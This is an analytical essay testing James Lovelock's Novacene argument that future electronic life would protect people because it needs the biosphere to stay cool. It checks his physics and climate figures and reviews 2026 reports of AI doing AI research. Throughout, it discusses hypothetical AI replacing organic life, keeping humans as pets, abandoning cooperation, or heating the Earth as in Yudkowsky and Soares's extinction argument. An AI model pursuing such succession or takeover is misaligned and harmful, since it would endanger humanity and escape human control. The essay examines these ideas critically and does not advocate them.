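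Once established, these beings would correct errors in their own design as soon as they found them, and "intentional selection" would replace natural selection. Lovelock still insisted that they were products of Darwinian evolution. He told Moore that the organism that leaves the most progeny succeeds, and that he expected this to be true of them too. Beings that design their descendants could choose to have few of them for the sake of the climate, but competition to leave the most progeny would favour those that ignored the climate.

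### Ten thousand times faster

Lovelock expected electronic life to think about 10,000 times faster than people. In the extract that Fisk reprinted, he began with a theoretical advantage of a million, called it improbable in practice, and reduced it to 10,000 without giving a calculation. He told Moore that the number was the ratio of signal speed in copper wire to signal speed in a nerve. That ratio is closer to his theoretical million. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the fastest nerves and about 200 million metres a second in wires, which makes wires about two million times faster.

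Lovelock seems to have used both figures in the book's joke about air travel. He wrote that a flight to Australia would be 10,000 times more boring for an electronic passenger and would seem to last about 3,000 years. A 24-hour flight would seem to last 27 years at 10,000 times our speed and 2,700 years at a million times our speed, so he probably worked out the joke before he reduced the number. Lovelock (2020), *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract published in the magazine Nautilus, contains another slip. It compares a cell that responds to light in about a second with electronic life that might respond in a femtosecond, and calls the electronic life a million million times faster. A femtosecond is a thousandth of a million-millionth of a second, so the true ratio is a thousand times larger.

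The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, only on electronic life being much faster than we are. At 10,000 times our speed, a one-minute conversation with a person would feel like a week to an electronic being. Lovelock also estimated that people are about 10,000 times faster than plants, which is the basis for his comparison of humans with plants.

The difference in speed also weakens part of his argument. He thought the Earth would stay habitable for organic life for several hundred million more years, which would seem like several trillion to electronic life. He admitted to Powell that electronic beings might not worry about anything so distant. If so, the brightening Sun gives them little reason to look after the Earth now. The warming that people are causing would be a better reason, since it is happening within decades.

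Lovelock expected progress to accelerate too, with big steps taking a few years, then a few months and finally a few seconds. He credited this to Moore's Law, though London Review of Books pointed out that the doubling of computing power had begun to slow. Even at full pace, Moore's Law would not have this effect, because each doubling takes two years, the hundredth as long as the first. The steps shorten only if computers design their successors and do it faster each time. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time in years is then

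2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

The 25th doubling takes less than four seconds, as Lovelock predicted, and the whole process is over within four years. This assumes that slow thinking is all that holds progress back. But Lovelock himself wrote that electronic beings could move no faster than we do, and a chip factory takes years to build however quickly its designers think.

### No date for "soon"

Lovelock thought the Novacene had already begun, but he did not say in the book when electronic life would take over. Powell noticed that its "soon" could mean decades or millennia. Lovelock told Moore that it was "very difficult to predict" when hyperintelligent beings would live among us. Appleyard gave a firmer date in a newspaper article about the book, writing that cyborgs would rule the world by the end of this century. Science Feedback's *Reviews of content from James Lovelock* lists an earlier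 interview under a headline that quotes him as saying robots would have taken over by then.

Lovelock was also unclear about how long the Novacene would last. Appleyard reported that it would last about a century because change would be so fast. Powell reported a figure of about a billion years in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*. Lovelock may have thought a century was long enough because it would seem like a million years to beings that think 10,000 times faster than we do. The larger figure fits better with his view that electronic life would be the last kind on Earth.

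### How far AI builds itself in 2026

Lovelock thought electronic life would start from scratch, as AlphaZero had, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which learned first from an enormous amount of human writing. Krzanowski's objection that AI does well only in narrow fields is weaker now, since a single model can write software, do advanced mathematics and discuss a poem.

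These models already do much of the work of building their successors, by the laboratories' own measures. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the process does not yet sustain itself. OpenAI acknowledged that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to step in during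 more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally posed the questions rejected both results.

The second premise is therefore much more plausible than it was in 2019. Current AI is helping to produce more capable AI, and OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. There is much less sign of replication, the other ability Lovelock predicted. A program can copy its own files, but people still mine the metals, make the chips and build the power stations. Until machines can do all of that, electronic life will depend on people for reasons unrelated to the climate.

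### Why electronic life would keep the peace

Lovelock put the upper temperature limit for both organic and electronic life at about 50 °C. He called the match a "remarkable chance", though by his own account it is hardly a coincidence. He thought electronic life could in theory stand 200 °C, but that an ocean planet hotter than 50 °C would become too corrosive for anything to survive. The limit comes from the Earth's water and would not apply on a dry planet.

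Lovelock's argument depended on electronic life staying on Earth. He told Moore that nowhere else in the Solar System would suit it better, and that Mars certainly would not. In *Novacene* he was less sure, writing that such beings would find oxygen a nuisance and the Earth far too wet for comfort, and might decide to move to Mars.

Lovelock expected electronic life to rely on organic life to keep the Earth cool. As an example, he asked Appleyard to compare a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. But he also expected electronic life to be good at geoengineering. Powell reports that one of his suggestions was to cover large areas of the Earth's surface with mirrors. If mirrors alone could keep the Earth cool enough, electronic life would not need organic life for cooling.

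Lovelock thought electronic life would protect organic life out of self-interest, so people would not have to give it rules against harming us. It would understand that overheating threatened it and that organic life could keep the planet cool. He therefore dismissed the wars between humans and robots shown in films, writing that "Gaia will keep the peace" (p. 30). This is a more serious argument than a hope that clever beings will be kind, because it identifies a motive, but it also makes the peace depend on that motive.

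The least developed part of the argument is the step from organic life to people. Forests and algae do most of the cooling that Lovelock had in mind, and they did it before there were people. When Moore asked why electronic life would need us, Lovelock answered that our function was "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", though electronic life would have plenty of intelligence itself. Appleyard quotes him as saying that it would maintain and tolerate us because of the useful things we do, without naming any. The London Review of Books also doubted that Gaia needs humans to control the climate, and wondered whether electronic life might keep us out of nostalgia or because it had a sense of humour.

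Krzanowski found a better reason in the book for machines to depend on people. On his reading, machines would need people at first because they could not assemble themselves from raw materials the way organic life once did. This is true of present machines, but it would stop being true once they could run their own mines and factories, whatever the planet's temperature.

### Plants, pets and Kew Gardens

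Lovelock's second reason for expecting good treatment was that people like plants. Someone asked him how a being could take an interest in a form of life 10,000 times slower than itself. He told Moore that he had responded by wondering why people go to Kew Gardens, the botanical garden in London. In the book he put humans in the plants' place and imagined electronic scientists exhibiting "collections of live humans". He also wrote that we would no more be masters of our creations than a much-loved pet is in charge of us (p. 119), and he advised readers to get used to thinking this way. He supposed that electronic life might entertain us, or that we might entertain it. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* summed up the possible human role as "pets and play-things".

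People's treatment of plants is not very reassuring, though. Kew Gardens keeps a small number of specimens of each species, but elsewhere people have cleared forests wherever they wanted the land. In 1992 Lovelock himself ranked the clearing of tropical forests above every other environmental danger. If electronic life treated us as we treat plants, some humans would live in excellent conditions, and the fate of the rest would depend on whether it wanted their land.

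Lovelock thought humans would have little say in the transition. In the Nautilus extract, he called negotiations between humans and AI "almost impossible to imagine". He asked how people could arrange their diplomacy so that they and the rest of organic life would have "a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the transition". He described this as a huge problem that experts could not solve, and offered no solution of his own.

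### Partnership, then replacement

Whenever Lovelock promised peace between electronic beings and organic life, he said it might not last. He wrote that electronic beings would need humans "initially at least" and might prefer to collaborate with organic life "for a while at least". He expected them to help keep the Earth a living planet in the short term, but wrote that nobody could guess or dictate what free-thinking beings would do in the long term.

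Lovelock guessed that electronic life might replace plants with devices that turn sunlight directly into electricity. He imagined trees that bore batteries instead of fruit, and told Mossman (2019) in a New Statesman interview that he pictured animals grazing on solar-powered plants. Without photosynthesis, the air would gradually lose its oxygen. Powell reports that the sky would turn from blue to brown. The planet would still regulate itself, but no longer for the benefit of "our form of biosphere alone" (p. 114). Lovelock wrote that Gaia would wear "a new inorganic coat" and that "organic Gaia will probably die". He did not expect electronic life to grieve for us, any more than we mourn our ancestor species.

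*Novacene* therefore contains two predictions that cannot both be true at the same time. During the partnership, electronic life depends on organic life to stay cool. By the time of the replacement, it can regulate the planet without organic life, so the fourth premise is no longer true and the reason for peace no longer applies. Lovelock did not explain what would end the partnership or how long it would last. He also wrote of a second biosphere "coexisting with the one we have now" (p. 99), which would be a gentler outcome, but he gave no reason to think the coexistence would be permanent.

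There is reason to expect electronic life to depend on the forests only briefly. Lovelock described Gaia as old and frail, and feared that a large volcanic eruption or an asteroid could destroy it. Any intelligent being whose survival depended on such a system would want a replacement ready. The self-interest that is supposed to make electronic life protect the forests would also lead it to develop a substitute for them. Once it had one, it might still keep the forests as a reserve, but it would no longer have to.

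Much of the publicity left out the second stage. Penguin Random House advertised a future in which "humans and artificial intelligence unite to save the Earth". The Economist wrote that AI might save humankind in the end. The London Review of Books described the book more accurately, warning that Lovelock was not suggesting human civilisation would be saved.

### Why he welcomed the succession

Lovelock looked forward to the Novacene even though he expected organic life to end in it. He believed that the universe had begun to understand itself through people, and only through them. Electronic life would continue this work with better minds. He again compared people to the first photosynthetic organisms, which prepared the way for something greater. He returned to the idea that information is the basis of the cosmos, and speculated that the purpose of intelligent life may be to turn everything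 into information. Readers who reject these last ideas might still want understanding to outlast us.

Lovelock believed that we are alone in the universe partly because evolution needed 3.7 billion years, more than a quarter of the universe's age, to produce a species that could study it. He also cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why aliens, if they exist, are not here already. Lovelock added that any earlier civilisation would have built artificial intelligence, which would have spread until astronomers could see it everywhere. Since they see no sign of it, there was probably no such civilisation.

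This conflicts with the argument for peace. Lovelock assumed that electronic life would spread across the universe when he argued that we are alone, but he assumed that it would stay on a planet where it was in danger of overheating when he argued that it would need our help. Perhaps it would stay at first and leave later, which is roughly what he predicted, but then its dependence on the Earth would be temporary too.

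Some of Lovelock's confidence may have come from his temperament. He told Powell that now he was over a hundred, an optimistic view was "the only one worth having". He told Mossman that people don't like to admit they are not evolution's "ultimate end-point". He was more doubtful in an interview with Prospect, saying that all species are doomed because they have to evolve and change, and that we like to think the change will be for the better but nobody can be sure.

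### The article of November 2021

Lovelock returned to the idea of disease in one of his last articles, which *The Guardian* published on 2 November 2021, during the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Lovelock, then 102, had told it to the newspaper's environment editor, Jonathan Watts. Futurism's *Gaia Returns* gives the headline as "Beware: Gaia may destroy humans before we destroy the Earth".

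In the text, which Mother Pelican's *4 BCE ~ The Beginning of the End of Patriarchy* (2021) reprinted, Lovelock complained that the United Nations was holding separate conferences on climate and biodiversity, which he considered one problem. He called greenhouse gases and the clearing of rainforests "genocidal acts". He wanted people to burn less fossil fuel, build nuclear power stations, stop cutting down tropical forests and deal with overpopulation, with an effort on the scale of a war economy. He wrote that if they did not learn to live in partnership with the Earth, the rest of life would "unconsciously" move the planet to a state in which humans might not be welcome. Covid-19, he wrote, "may well have been one negative feedback", and he warned that Gaia would "try harder next time with something even nastier". The text does not mention electronic life.

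To count as a negative feedback, the pandemic would have to result from the damage people do and reduce it. The first condition might hold, because people who clear forests and trade in wild animals expose themselves to new viruses, though scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from. The second mostly fails. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. This was about 0.2 per cent of humanity, and population growth at the time made up for it in less than three months. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020 and returned almost to their earlier level the next year. If Covid-19 was a feedback, it was far too weak to regulate anything. The phrase "try harder" also suggests an intention that Lovelock had ruled out two sentences earlier with the word "unconsciously".

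In 2006 Lovelock described people as an infection and the Earth as the patient. In 2021 he described a real infection as one of the Earth's defences against people. This would lead to the first of his four outcomes, in which the invading organisms, here people, die. In *Novacene*, by contrast, electronic life arrives in time to cool the planet and keeps people on as collaborators. Both futures are possible, depending on whether the new beings or the planet's next response comes first.

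## Would electronic life need living things to stay cool?

Lovelock's hope for peace between electronic and organic life depends on two physical claims, that heat threatens electronic life and that electronic life needs living things to keep the heat down. These are the third and fourth premises of his argument. Appleyard reports Lovelock's view that organic life can maintain Gaia but silicon chips alone could not. Lovelock told Moore that if the living part died, the whole system would become a dead rocky planet again.

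Both claims are weaker than Lovelock thought. Electronics can stand much more heat than people can, and there are several ways to cool a planet without plants. Living things do offer a cooling system that already works and that nobody has to build or repair.

### Where the limit of 50 °C came from

Lovelock usually put the upper limit for both kinds of life at about 50 °C, but he gave 47 °C in *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from *Novacene*. He had seen that figure on weather charts in the hot summer of 2018, and it is close to the most that people can bear. He also had evidence from the 1940s, when he and his colleague Owen Lidwell had to find out how much heat destroys skin cells and burned themselves rather than anaesthetised rabbits. A copper rod burned them in one second at 60 °C and in a minute at 50 °C. Five minutes of contact below 50 °C did no damage.

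Ordinary computer chips can work in heat that would kill a person. Manufacturers typically rate consumer chips for surroundings of up to 70 °C, industrial chips for 85 °C, and chips for cars and military equipment for 125 °C. Circuits made of silicon carbide can withstand much more heat. Engineers at NASA's Glenn Research Center kept some running for a year at 500 °C, and others for 60 days in a chamber that reproduced the surface of Venus, at 460 °C and about 90 times the Earth's air pressure. Those circuits had fewer than 200 transistors each, while a leading AI chip has more than 100 billion, so nobody can yet build a computer that could run AI on Venus.

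A chip running at 80 °C can also shed its heat into air at 50 °C without a refrigerator. Where some part has to be colder than its surroundings, the least work W needed to remove an amount of heat Q is

W = Q(T_hot − T_cold)/T_cold

with temperatures in kelvins. Keeping a room at 25 °C when it is 50 °C outside takes at least 25/298, or 8 per cent, of the heat removed. Real coolers need several times that, which is still affordable. In 2014 Lovelock himself advised people to retreat into air-conditioned cities. The same remedy would suit electronic life better, because it would have no farms to leave outside.

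Electronic life would still benefit from a cool planet. Transistors leak more current as they get hotter, so hot chips waste power and wear out sooner. Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum energy of kT ln 2, where k is a constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Going from 15 °C to 50 °C raises that minimum by 12 per cent. An intelligent machine would therefore have reason to prefer a cooler planet, but a preference would give it less reason to keep peace with living things than a need would.

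### The danger of a hot ocean

Lovelock knew that electronics tolerate heat, and based his temperature limit on the Earth's oceans instead. He argued that if the sea surface reached the forties Celsius, water vapour would trap so much heat that the warming would reinforce itself. The Earth would end up like Venus, probably after passing through a stage of supercritical steam, which is neither liquid nor gas and can dissolve rock.

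But the steam would require a planet much hotter than his limit of 47 °C. Water becomes supercritical only above 374 °C and 218 times normal air pressure. At 47 °C the air would just be hot and damp, and engineers know how to deal with that. Chip makers routinely test their products for 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 per cent humidity. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney, and over two years they failed at one eighth of the rate of similar servers on land.

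Lovelock's position is easier to defend if 47 °C is read as a point of no return. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, simulated the future Earth with a three-dimensional climate model. With carbon dioxide fixed at 400 ppm, the average temperature was 36 °C under a Sun 14 per cent brighter than today's and 75 °C under a Sun 20 per cent brighter. The temperature therefore rises steeply somewhere between those two levels of brightness, and 47 °C falls within that rise. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give 47 to 67 °C as the typical range in which a moist greenhouse begins, a state in which water vapour rises high enough for sunlight to split it and the hydrogen escapes to space.

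But the simulated planet was stable at 75 °C, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate that it would take about 3 billion years to lose its oceans. A true runaway, in which the oceans boil away, would be much quicker. Estimates of how much brighter the Sun must be to start one range from 10 to 21 per cent, depending on the climate model.

So the third premise holds in the end, because the Sun will grow bright enough to ruin the Earth for any kind of electronics. How much that matters to electronic life depends on how long it will take.

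### How long the biosphere has left

In 1982 Lovelock and the marine chemist Michael Whitfield made the first estimate. They calculated that weathering under a brighter Sun would lower carbon dioxide to 150 ppm in about 100 million years, and took that level as the minimum plants could live on. Lovelock was still using the figure in 2016.

By then, other scientists had greatly raised the estimate of how long the biosphere would last. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out in 1992 that some plants, including maize and many grasses, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can live on 10 ppm. On that basis, they estimated that the biosphere would last another 900 million years.

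The next large change came from Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, who reconsidered how weathering responds to heat. They used the standard formula

W/W₀ = e^((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)^β

W is the rate of weathering, T the temperature and p the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil, and the zeros mark reference values close to today's. Tₑ sets how strongly weathering depends on temperature, and β how strongly it depends on carbon dioxide. Caldeira and Kasting had used a Tₑ of about 14 degrees, which means that 10 degrees of warming doubles the rate. Recent data suggest a Tₑ of 30 to 40 degrees, which means that the same warming raises the rate by only about a third. Carbon dioxide then falls more slowly, and in the new model it even rises for a while, so plants don't starve for lack of it and eventually die of heat instead.

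Graham and colleagues also raised the heat limit for plants from 50 °C to 65 °C. Their evidence includes a grass that grows by hot springs and can survive having its roots at 65 °C for ten hours a day for weeks, provided that the roots contain a fungus infected with a particular virus.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf gave two more reasons why life might last longer. Their model warms less than the simpler ones used earlier, and cacti and similar plants, which can recycle the carbon dioxide they breathe out, might survive on 1 ppm of it. Some uncertainty remains about reactions on the ocean floor, which also remove carbon dioxide. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) concludes that land life probably has at least a billion years left even when these reactions are included.

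The last column converts each estimate into time as electronic life would experience it, if it thinks 10,000 times faster than people.

| Estimate | Years left for land plants | What kills them | Subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield (1982) | 100 million | Lack of carbon dioxide | 1 trillion |
| Caldeira and Kasting (1992) | 900 million | Lack of carbon dioxide | 9 trillion |
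| Graham and colleagues (2024) | 1.6 to 1.86 billion | Heat | 16 to 19 trillion |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) | 1.35 to 1.87 billion | Either | 14 to 19 trillion |

The Sun therefore gives electronic life almost no reason to act now, and Lovelock admitted to Powell that it might not worry about an end so far away. Even a wise being that cared about its distant future would know it had trillions of subjective years to find another way of keeping cool.

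### Nearer dangers

Human-caused warming is much faster. According to Balbi and Lingam, the greenhouse gases people have added trap an extra 2.7 watts per square metre. A few more degrees would greatly harm people and many other species. Electronic life could tolerate far more warming, since the Earth's average temperature is about 15 °C and would have to rise by 32 degrees to reach Lovelock's limit. He called this very unlikely in the imaginable future, although he thought feedbacks might take over at around 30 °C. For now, a few degrees of warming would hurt machines mainly through floods, storms, failing power grids and harm to the people who maintain the machines.

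Lovelock was more worried about accidents. He feared that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might kill so much of an ageing biosphere that it stopped removing carbon dioxide and the planet overheated. He wanted the Earth kept as cool as possible to leave some margin against this. This is his best answer to the timescale problem, because a disaster could come at any time.

He overstated the odds, however. He wrote that we are three times more likely to suffer an impact than the dinosaurs were, because craters on the Moon show that strikes became more frequent 290 million years ago. The first dinosaurs appeared roughly 50 million years after that increase, so they faced the same risk.

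The overheating would also be slow. Volcanoes release about 7.5 trillion moles of carbon dioxide a year, the figure Graham and colleagues use, and the air at 400 ppm holds about 71,000 trillion. If all removal stopped and all the gas stayed in the air, the amount would take more than 9,000 years to double. In reality it would take longer, because the ocean would absorb much of the gas and bare rock would go on weathering, which also removes it. Dead plants would release carbon faster as they decayed. Living plants hold about 450 billion tons of carbon, roughly half as much as the air does, and if they died they could release it within decades. That would be a severe shock to any survivors, but it would not bring the planet close to 47 °C.

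A cautious machine might still want protection against such a disaster, but it would have little reason to rely on forests, since the accident Lovelock feared would destroy them.

### What it would take to replace the forests

Living things cool the Earth over the long term mainly by speeding up the weathering of rock. Volcanoes emit 7.5 trillion moles of carbon dioxide a year, or 330 million tons, and something has to remove it all to keep the climate steady. Graham and colleagues report experiments suggesting that plants speed up weathering by a factor of two to ten. Without plants, weathering at today's temperature would remove only a half to a tenth of the gas, and machines would have to remove the remaining 170 to 300 million tons a year.

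Present designs for capturing carbon dioxide from the air use very roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of energy per ton. At that rate the job would take 330 to 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, so replacing the living world's main long-term cooling effect might take about as much energy as they already use. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to build the equipment and store the carbon. It also leaves out the carbon that would escape from dead forests, which would have to be removed much faster. Existing capture plants remove only a tiny fraction of the amount needed, but a large industry could do the job, and it would be well within the reach of beings thousands of times more intelligent than people.

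They would not have to hurry either, because volcanic gas builds up so slowly.

Machines could also take this kind of cooling further than plants can. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, carbon dioxide must fall to 135 ppm after 500 million years, 34 ppm after a billion and 0.45 ppm after 2 billion to keep the Earth at today's temperature. Most plants stop growing somewhere between 30 and 100 ppm, and even the hardiest may need about 1 ppm, but electronic life needs no carbon dioxide. Late in its history, the Earth would be coolest with too little carbon dioxide for plants to live, which is the reverse of what Lovelock's fourth premise requires.

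The other substitutes keep out sunlight. In the simulations, a Sun about 10 per cent brighter warms the planet by 15 °C, the low estimate of how much warmer a lifeless Earth would eventually become. To offset that warming, a substitute would have to keep out roughly 9 per cent of the sunlight.

Lovelock suggested mirrors on the ground. Each square metre of mirror might send 100 watts more back to space than the ground it covers, a reasonable average once clouds and night are included. At that rate, offsetting today's 2.7 watts per square metre would take 14 million square kilometres of mirrors, about the area of Antarctica. Offsetting 15 °C of warming would take nearly three quarters of the land. The technology is simple and the mirrors would last, but they would compete for space with forests, farms and solar panels.

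Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth without taking up land. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 15 million tons of sulphur dioxide there and cooled the world by around half a degree for a year or two. The particles fall out within a couple of years, so somebody has to keep adding more, or the heat quickly returns. Larger doses are also less efficient, because the particles merge and fall sooner. This method would suit a short emergency better than cooling the Earth for a billion years.

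A sunshade in space would keep the Earth cool for longer. The astronomer Roger Angel proposed one in 2006, made of trillions of small, thin spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, towards the Sun. It would block 1.8 per cent of the sunlight and weigh about 20 million tons. A shade that blocked 9 per cent would weigh five times as much, more than any existing rockets could lift. Once it was in place, its owners could enlarge it as the Sun brightened, to block about another 1 per cent of the sunlight every 100 million years.

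Haqq-Misra and Wolf also mention larger projects, such as moving the Earth outwards or removing matter from the Sun to slow its brightening. Because sunlight weakens with the square of distance, an orbit 10 per cent wider would offset a 20 per cent increase in the Sun's brightness. These ideas are speculative, but plants will probably have died out 2 billion years from now, so anyone who wants a cool Earth then will need something like them.

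Electronic life could also leave the Earth. It would need no air, water or soil, and it would have constant sunlight in space. Getting rid of heat is harder there without air or water to carry it away, but a surface at 50 °C radiates about 600 watts per square metre, so large enough radiators would work. Lovelock told Powell that electronic life might migrate to another world once the Earth became unbearable.

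Keeping the biosphere would therefore save electronic life effort and reduce its risk. The biosphere runs on sunlight, repairs itself, and would keep working if the machines made a mistake or lost power. Sensible machines would test a replacement before shutting it down. That is a good argument for patience in the early years, but it gets weaker with each substitute that works.

### The heat that machines make

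Lovelock saw electronic life as the cure for an overheating planet and said little about the heat it would produce. In *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, a 2025 article in The Ecologist, the environmental writer Herbert Girardet suggested that Lovelock had focused on the science of AI and may have overlooked the "ever-increasing energy demands of the Novacene". He cited plans for a single data centre that would use five gigawatts, and estimates that cooling can take 40 per cent of a data centre's energy. A warmer climate would raise that share. The best new centres use a much smaller share for cooling, and Google reports that cooling and other overheads add only about 9 per cent to the energy its centres use for computing.

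Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat. Data centres use 485 TWh a year, which is a steady 55 gigawatts. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is 0.0001 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam calculate that all human energy use produces about 0.04 watts per square metre. The extra greenhouse effect is about 25,000 times as strong as the direct heat from data centres.

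The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply data centres matters much more than the heat from the computers. At the world's average mix of fuels, generating the data centres' electricity would emit roughly 200 million tons a year. One year's emissions at that rate raise the concentration by 0.026 ppm and at first trap about 0.0003 watts per square metre, which is already three times the direct heat. The computers give off heat only while they run, but on average about half of the gas remains in the air over the following century, and in that time it traps around 150 times as much heat as the computers gave off in the year. Girardet's worry is therefore justified at present because of coal and gas, and clean electricity would remove most of the problem.

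It would not remove the heat itself, and that could matter if energy use kept growing. Balbi and Lingam derive the warming ΔT that an extra heat flow Q would cause:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

T₀ is the starting temperature, 288 K, A is again the albedo, and S, the strength of sunlight, is 1,360 watts per square metre. Warming of 1 °C takes 3.3 watts per square metre, and 6 °C takes about 20. They chose 6 °C as a danger mark because one modelling study found that fast warming of that size might make the world's biodiversity collapse. Reaching Lovelock's limit of 47 °C would take 125. Starting from the data centres of 2025, steady growth would produce that much heat after the following number of years:

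| Yearly growth | 1 °C warmer | 6 °C warmer | 47 °C average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,040 | 1,220 | 1,400 |
| 3% | 350 | 410 | 470 |
| 15% | 74 | 87 | 100 |

The last row is close to the recent growth of data centres, but it is not a forecast. For the Earth to reach 47 °C, their energy use would have to grow more than a millionfold, to about 3,000 times what humanity uses today. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would bring the dates forward a little. Balbi and Lingam find that even if total energy use grows by only 1 per cent a year, a planet like the Earth stops being habitable within about 1,000 years of the start of the growth.

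The energy source makes some difference. Nuclear power, which Lovelock favoured, adds all its heat to the planet. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, and add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. If the panels are perfectly black, the extra heat is about 30 per cent of the power they collect. At 3 per cent growth, using solar instead of nuclear power would delay the same warming by only about 40 years.

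The first serious heat problem for a growing electronic civilisation might well be its own waste heat, millions of years before the Sun became a concern. Forests would be little help, because weathering is far too slow to keep up with energy use that doubles every 23 years, as it does at 3 per cent growth. Balbi and Lingam discuss three remedies, which are to stop growing, to shade the planet, or to move the work that produces the most heat into space.

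The physicist Orfeu Bertolami (2026), in *The new Geological Age that never was*, argues that replacing human labour with AI-driven machines would inevitably divert energy "from the real world to the virtual one". He proposes that people set a quota on how much of the world's energy such machines may use. His concerns are fairness and the present climate crisis, and he does not calculate waste heat, but a cap is also the only solution to the heat problem for machines that stay on Earth. The cap could be high, since warming of 1 °C corresponds to about 80 times humanity's present energy use. However, a quota works only while people control the power supply, and in the Novacene they would not.

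Electronic life that valued energy more than comfort might prefer a hot planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, suggest that it might heat the Earth as a side effect of using as much energy as it could. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so beings that can stand a hotter surface can use more power. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, accepting an average of 47 °C instead of 16 °C would allow nearly 40 times as much waste heat, and accepting 100 °C would allow about 130 times as much. Feedbacks would reduce the gain, and a being that could work in space might find it easier to expand there.

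## Would machines that need the biosphere protect people?

If the substitutes for forests, soils and algae failed or took too long to build, electronic life would need the biosphere to keep cool, as Lovelock thought, and would have a strong interest in its health. Lovelock concluded from this that electronic beings would act on that interest (his fifth premise) and would look after people along with the rest of organic life (his sixth). Neither conclusion follows from the need for cooling alone.

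### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

People are intelligent and depend on the biosphere for food and air, yet they are still warming the planet decades after learning that they were doing so. Lovelock expected better of electronic beings, which he told Powell would "know all the tricks". He thought the Novacene might become "one of the most peaceful ages of the Earth" (p. 117, quoted in *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*).

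According to The Day's *The future*, Meehan Crist, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, objected that Lovelock ignored the possibility that people might learn to curb their emissions, and so made our most destructive habits look natural. Her objection raises a problem for his argument. If intelligence and dependence on the biosphere are enough to make a species look after its climate, people should manage it too, without electronic life to rescue them. Otherwise, he has to explain what electronic life would have that we lack.

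More intelligence might be part of the answer, but one cause of the human failure has little to do with intelligence. A cool climate is a public good, meaning that everyone enjoys it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Imagine ten electronic agents sharing a planet. Each can spend 3 units of energy on cooling, which is worth 1 unit to every agent, including the one that paid. Each payment therefore costs 3 and produces 10. If k of the other agents pay, an agent ends up with

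k + 1 − 3 = k − 2 if it pays

k if it does not

| Other agents that pay | Result of paying | Result of not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

If all ten agents contribute, each gains 7 units, and if none do, each gains nothing. Yet each agent is 2 units better off not contributing, whatever the others do. Countries deciding whether to cut their emissions face much the same problem. An agent a million times cleverer than a person would reach the same answer faster.

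Lovelock's views on evolution make the problem harder. He told Appleyard that natural selection was "the driving force" behind the Novacene and that nobody could avoid it. In the Nautilus extract, he wrote that his word "cyborg" could cover anything from a microorganism to a pachyderm, which sounds like an ecosystem full of competitors. If nine agents contribute and a tenth does not, the nine gain 6 each and the tenth gains 9. If they all use their gains to copy themselves, the tenth leaves 50% more descendants than each of the others, and its kind spreads.

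A machine that benefited from the biosphere without helping to preserve it would be like the cheat in biologists' objection to Gaia, an organism that benefits from a regulated environment without helping to regulate it. The best answer then was that organisms regulate the environment through by-products of what they do anyway. That would not help electronic life much, because machines that left a forest standing would give up land they could use for solar panels or factories.

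### How electronic life might cooperate

Greater foresight would not change the result if the agents met only once, but it could if they met repeatedly. Suppose that each agent pays as long as all the others have paid, and stops for good if any of them cheats. A cheat then gains 9 instead of 7 in one round and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the value an agent puts on a gain in the next round, as a share of the same gain now. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

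7/(1 − δ) ≥ 9

which means that δ must be at least 2/9. Agents would only have to value the next round at 22 per cent of the present one, which is not much to ask. They would also have to believe the threat, though carrying it out would hurt the agents that had paid as well.

The length of a round matters a great deal to beings that think 10,000 times faster than we do. If they could detect cheating only once a year, from its effect on the climate, the next round would be 10,000 subjective years away. They would cooperate only if they discounted the future by no more than about 0.015 per cent per subjective year. If they could inspect one another every hour, the next round would be only about one subjective year away, and almost any agent that cared about its future would cooperate, so good inspection would do more for the climate than great wisdom.

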